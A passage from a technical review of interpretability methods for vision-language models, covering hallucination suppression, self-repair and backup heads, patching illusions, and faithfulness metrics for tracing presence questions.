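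Liu and colleagues compare the suppression with scaling random sublayers, not with a constant shift. In three models, they scaled the same number of randomly chosen sublayers, with five draws for each. The rate of false "Yes" answers rose by 1.1 points in Qwen, 7.2 in Llama and 0.7 in InternVL3-8B. The selected sublayers therefore have a particular effect on the answer, since scaling random ones does not favour "No". But this control cannot show whether the selected sublayers affect the evidence about the object or only the preference for one answer.

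Liu and colleagues also set the grounding group's outputs to zero on the 100 tuning questions. Accuracy fell to 50% or 51% in every model, and four of the five answered "No" to every question. This intervention is severe because it removes 11 to 29 sublayers, including the first MLP in Qwen and InternVL3-14B. They report no comparison with zeroing random sublayers.

Halving the grounding group's outputs, as was done to the hallucination group in four models, had little effect on accuracy. In InternVL3-14B, it reduced false "Yes" answers by 60%, from 10 of 50 to 4 of 50, while accuracy rose from 87% to 89%. Halving the hallucination group's outputs in the same model reduced false "Yes" answers by 42%. The sample is small, but this weakens the claim that only the hallucination group produces such reductions.

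Liu and colleagues also compared scaling with inference-time intervention, which trains a classifier on each attention head to separate correct from wrong answers and then shifts the head's output along the learned direction. Inference-time intervention lowered the rate of false "Yes" answers by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling. They conclude that no single direction captures the hallucination signal. They also found that the leading direction in each sublayer accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation among wrong answers, averaged over each model's group. In InternVL3-8B, however, inference-time intervention did slightly better than scaling (11.0 points compared with 10.0). If both methods mainly make the model say "No" more often, the averages measure the size of that shift rather than how well each method captures hallucination.

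### Transfer to attributes and relations

Without changing the settings, Liu and colleagues applied the suppression to AMBER, a benchmark with separate questions about existence, attributes and relations. These are the relative reductions in false "Yes" answers, with a dash where there was no meaningful reduction:

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | – | 36% |
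| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15% | – | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 42% | 23% | 47% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 17% | 39% |
| InternVL3-14B | – | 3% | – |

They conclude that object and relation hallucinations share much of their mechanism, whereas attribute hallucinations are partly separate. But the correct answer to every AMBER question they used is "No". A model that always said "No" would have no hallucinations on this test, so the test cannot detect the extra misses that appear on POPE.

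The differences between the columns still need an explanation, because a shift towards "No" should affect attribute questions too. It might change fewer attribute answers if the models are more confident in their wrong "Yes" answers to those questions. Comparing the logit differences for the three kinds of question before the intervention would test this. In Qwen, relations also improved more than existence, the kind of question closest to the one used to select the sublayers. A mechanism specific to objects would explain this less easily than many relation answers being close to the threshold.

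### What a sublayer combines

A sublayer can have a small effect even when its parts have large ones, because their effects can cancel. Each attention sublayer in LLaVA-1.6 adds up the outputs of 32 heads. If one head raises the correct answer's score by 1 and another lowers it by 0.9, restoring both together has little effect, and the sublayer may enter neither group. Such cancellation is plausible because Jiang, Wu and colleagues found heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it in the same broad range of layers.

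A sublayer's effect may also come mostly through later sublayers. The first MLP is Qwen's strongest grounding component by *d*, but it may matter only because later layers can't process the image without its output. Path patching from that MLP to the final residual stream would remove the part of its effect that passes through later heads.

Liu and colleagues do not separate token positions either. LLaVA's three strongest grounding sublayers are the MLPs in layers 17, 18 and 20. In the related LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues found that MLPs matter at the object's name in middle layers and at the answer position in later ones. The three MLPs are near the layers where this shift happens, so they might add image information to the word "dog" or turn information about whether a dog is present into "Yes" or "No". Restoring them at one kind of position at a time would help distinguish these roles.

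## What these traces cannot show on their own

Better photographs, larger samples and corrected labels would fix many of the problems described so far. Other limits come from the methods themselves and affect even careful experiments. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from text-only language models.

### Readable but not used

Even if the logit lens reads "Yes" after layer 15, that state may play no part in the final answer.

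Later layers can remove what earlier ones wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If LLaVA works this way, "dog" might be readable at a patch showing a cat only because the next layer has not yet removed it. But GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, and the seven families do not include Vicuna, LLaVA's language model.

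Lens curves can also rise above their final value. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, traced the lead of the correct answer through six Pythia language models. In the four smaller models, the lead peaked before the last layer and then shrank, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. The lamp curve for LLaVA, which peaked around layer 20, may likewise include support for "Yes" that later layers remove.

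A component can write answer words and still push the model towards the wrong answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They selected neurons and other directions whose weights visibly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the other directions had no effect, and others pushed against the correct verdict on both true and false statements. If a model is asked whether a picture contains a dog, a neuron whose weights favour "Yes" might likewise push towards "No" when the dog is there and towards "Yes" when it is not, and its weights alone would not reveal this.

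Patching can test whether the model uses the information that a trace reveals. Zhou and colleagues used it to show that a leg count readable in the middle layers had little influence on the answer. However, a null result can be misleading, because interventions can miss components that the model does use.

### Backup components

Suppose head A detects the dog in a photograph and adds 4 to the logit difference ("Yes" minus "No"). Head B, in a later layer, can also detect the dog, but it writes to the residual stream only if A's evidence is missing there. All other components together contribute −1.

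| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | "Yes" minus "No" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| A | – | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 4 | – | 3 | Yes |
| A and B | – | – | −1 | No |

A researcher who removes one head at a time would conclude that neither head A nor head B matters. Direct logit attribution would assign 4 to A and 0 to B, which is correct for the intact model but does not show that the model would still give the same answer without A.

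McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of disagreement in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. Many attention layers with a large direct contribution had little effect when replaced, because later layers compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed backups because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but this Chinchilla model was trained without this.

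Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct word's logit and the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Part of it came from the final normalisation, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector. By a rough estimate, this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect.

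Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured because repair is incomplete. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if their measured effects are smaller than their true effects. This reasoning does not apply to a case like head A, where the repair is complete.

A stronger safeguard is to hold suspected backups at their clean-run outputs while removing the main component. If B stays at 0 while the researcher removes A, the logit difference falls to −1 and reveals A's role. To find B in the first place, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone:

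$$\text{growth}(B) = \text{effect}(B \mid A \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(B \mid A \text{ intact})$$

In the example, this is 4 − 0 = 4. (They measure effects using the whole output distribution instead of two logits.) They prove that if a backup is completely dormant, measuring single components in the intact model may not distinguish it from an irrelevant head.

The test of this method used the sentences about Mary and John, where GPT-2 small has eight documented backups. Removing the three main name-copying heads changes the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ranking heads by growth placed a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. But the method only finds backups for heads the researcher has already identified. For presence questions, a researcher could remove the strongest heads in LLaVA's layers 11 to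 16 and then retest all the others.

### Whether backups are really dormant

Ahmad and colleagues propose a different explanation for most self-repair. They varied the strength λ of the main signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of another component *r* to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

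A negative slope γ means that the component opposes the main signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold for other directions, because all the directions tested had readable links to words for truth or falsity.

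The two explanations predict different results for a presence question. Removing a dormant backup from the intact model has no effect, whereas removing a component that counteracts the evidence for a dog should make "Yes" more likely.

The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads from each Pythia model until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, which left the correct answer slightly further ahead. The 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12. Removing single heads may therefore be more informative in larger models, but Kim and colleagues found more redundant heads in larger VLMs. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted the heads needed to supply or destroy an answer, while Gupta and colleagues measured how much of a fixed loss the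 other heads made up.

VLMs show a pattern similar to the one in the worked example, though the cause may be different. Lietzow and colleagues removed all 21 promoting heads from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 85.5% of the cases where this changed the answer, no single head's removal was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Removing one head still lowered the usual colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Many of these cases may therefore involve small contributions that add up, with no head replacing another. Counting changed answers cannot distinguish the two, but the logit difference can, since it does not move at all when a backup compensates completely. (Whole routes can also act as backups, as Salazar and colleagues found with the question tokens in Qwen3-VL.)

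### Patches that activate a dormant route

Most of the patches described so far replace the whole output of a head or sublayer, or the whole state at a position. To find out exactly how a model encodes "the dog is present", a researcher might instead patch a single direction *v* and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here *v* has length 1, *h_A* comes from the source run and *h_B* from the target run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises for directions that change the answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a direction may change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

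Their smallest example translates easily into a presence question. Let *x* be +1 if the photograph contains a dog and −1 if it does not. The model stores three numbers and computes the answer from them:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \Delta = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third number contains the evidence. The model never uses the first number, which varies with the photograph, and the second is always zero, although a nonzero value could change the answer.

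Patching from the dog photograph, (1, 0, 1), into the one without a dog, (−1, 0, −1), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 1, −1) and raises Δ from −1 to 2 − 1 = 1. The model answers "Yes", although the third number is still −1, which indicates no dog. Because the direction combines the first and second numbers, the difference between the photographs in the first number also changes the second from 0 to 1, a value that no photograph produces.

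Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, in an MLP that plays little part in choosing between Mary and John. Patching one direction there reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, but replacing the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction learned in the residual stream passed the same test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

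Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the small example, the third number is the genuine direction, but it keeps only 20% of its effect once they remove the part that the output ignores, while the misleading direction keeps 40%. This calculation leaves the remaining parts shorter than unit vectors. If both are rescaled to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, each keeps its full effect. The test therefore cannot identify the genuine direction in this network under either calculation. This may happen only in networks with a single output number, whereas GPT-2's MLP writes 768.

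Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components may share a signal, so that no single one changes the answer. The dispute is partly about terminology, since Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about the network rather than illusions.

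One can check a direction by comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole component. If patching a supposed "presence" direction in an MLP changes the answer from "No" to "Yes" but patching the MLP's entire output has no effect, the direction is suspect. It could still be genuine if the MLP contained two signals that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation.

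### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers can test a list of important components by replacing everything else, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a set of paths. One measure of faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers replace the other components.

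As an illustration, say that a model correctly answers "Yes" about a dog on grass with a logit difference of 4. The listed heads contribute 2 by detecting the dog. Components that respond to the grass contribute 1, and components that favour "Yes" for any presence question contribute another 1. If the contributions simply add up, the same list of heads gets three different scores:

| States that replace everything else | "Yes" minus "No" | Faithfulness |
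|---|---|---|
| From the same photograph with the dog painted out | 4 | 100% |
| From a photograph of an empty kitchen, with the same question | 3 | 75% |
| Zeros | 2 | 50% |

Replacing activations with those from the painted-out photograph tests whether the heads account for the effect of the dog when the scene and the question are still supplied. Replacing them with zeros tests whether the heads can produce the answer without the scene or the question. Both scores are valid, but a score means little unless researchers also report which replacement they used.

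The measured effect of a single component varies for a similar reason: it depends on what replaces the component's output. Replacing a head's output with its average over equal numbers of photographs with and without dogs roughly removes the head's evidence about whether a dog is present. Replacing it with the head's output from a photograph without a dog supplies evidence that no dog is present. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, the average moves λ from 1 to about 0, and the swap moves it to −1. If the response is linear, the swap has twice the effect, so two studies using different replacements could report effects for the same head that differ by a factor of two.

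### Several explanations for one answer

A perfect faithfulness score would not show that an explanation is the only one. In the backup example, A and B can each produce "Yes" without the other, so two circuits score 100%.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common this is in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. They found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the internal states under intervention. Such a search is impossible in a VLM. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, which gives more than 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of heads.

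Different algorithms can also give the same answers to presence questions. A model might search the picture for the object named in the question, or it might list everything in the picture and check whether the name is on the list. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the question can help distinguish the two. If the model searches, the relevant heads should copy from different patches after the change. If it makes a list first, much the same image information should reach the text positions with either word. Either result could still fit several more detailed mechanisms, so it would support one explanation without ruling out all the others.

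### Finding the source of an error and correcting it

Researchers often try to confirm a location by changing the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. According to Makelov and colleagues, the study found that editing weights can change a fact even when those weights do not seem to store it. They suggest this happens because a small change to an MLP's weights can create the same kind of dormant route as a patch along one direction.

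An edit can correct a model's answer without acting where the error began. If a model mistakes a vase for a lamp because the image tokens are ambiguous, lowering the "Yes" logit in the last layer could correct the answer, but the error would still originate in the image tokens. A better check is to make comparable edits at many locations, including some with weak tracing effects, and see whether stronger tracing effects predict more successful edits. Whatever the result, an edit may still be useful for reducing hallucinations.

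### How well the methods perform on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares tracing methods on four tasks and five language models. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which scores each component's importance, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. DAS was best at finding the part of a state that encodes a particular variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many rarely active parts, were no better than individual neurons.

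*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods improved circuit finding, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. Non-linear methods improved the search for variables.

A method can score high on this benchmark without recovering a circuit known to be correct. The circuit task measures faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, so the scores may depend on the choice of ablation. The variable task checks whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour as expected, but intervening on a dormant route could also produce that change. Since the benchmark covers language models, it doesn't show how the methods rank on image tokens.

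### Which models researchers can trace

The VLMs traced in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Kim and colleagues cover models from 1 to 13 billion, and Salazar and colleagues include a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but neither team asked presence questions. The largest model tested on presence questions in these experiments is InternVL3-14B. Redundancy and self-repair both change with size, so these results may not hold for much larger models.

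All of these models have public weights. Patching requires access to a model's internal states, which the developers of closed models do not normally give to users. Outsiders can still edit the photograph or reword the question and record the answer. A developer's own staff can patch the model, as Gurnee and colleagues' work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows.

### A test for each kind of claim

A component can pass some tests and fail others. In the backup example, head A is sufficient and normally used, but not necessary. Head B meets none of these three criteria, although it can take over when A fails.

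The tests below use a photograph of a dog, a copy with the dog painted out, and the question "Is there a dog in the image?" They measure the logit difference between the "Yes" and "No" tokens that the model actually produces. Each patch needs patches of many randomly chosen components as controls.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the state encodes the dog | Decode it on new photographs with and without dogs, keeping the question the same | "Dog" scores equally high on both |
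| Sufficient: the state can restore "Yes" | Copy it from the dog photograph's run into the painted-out copy's run | The logit difference stays at its painted-out value |
| Necessary: "Yes" depends on the state | Copy it from the painted-out copy's run into the dog photograph's run | The logit difference stays at its original value |
| Normally used: the component contributes in the intact model | Make the same replacement while holding suspected backups at their outputs for the dog photograph | The logit difference still stays at its original value |
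| Complete: the list includes every component that can supply the evidence | Replace all the listed components together, leave the others free to respond, and repeat with a different ablation | The model still answers "Yes" |
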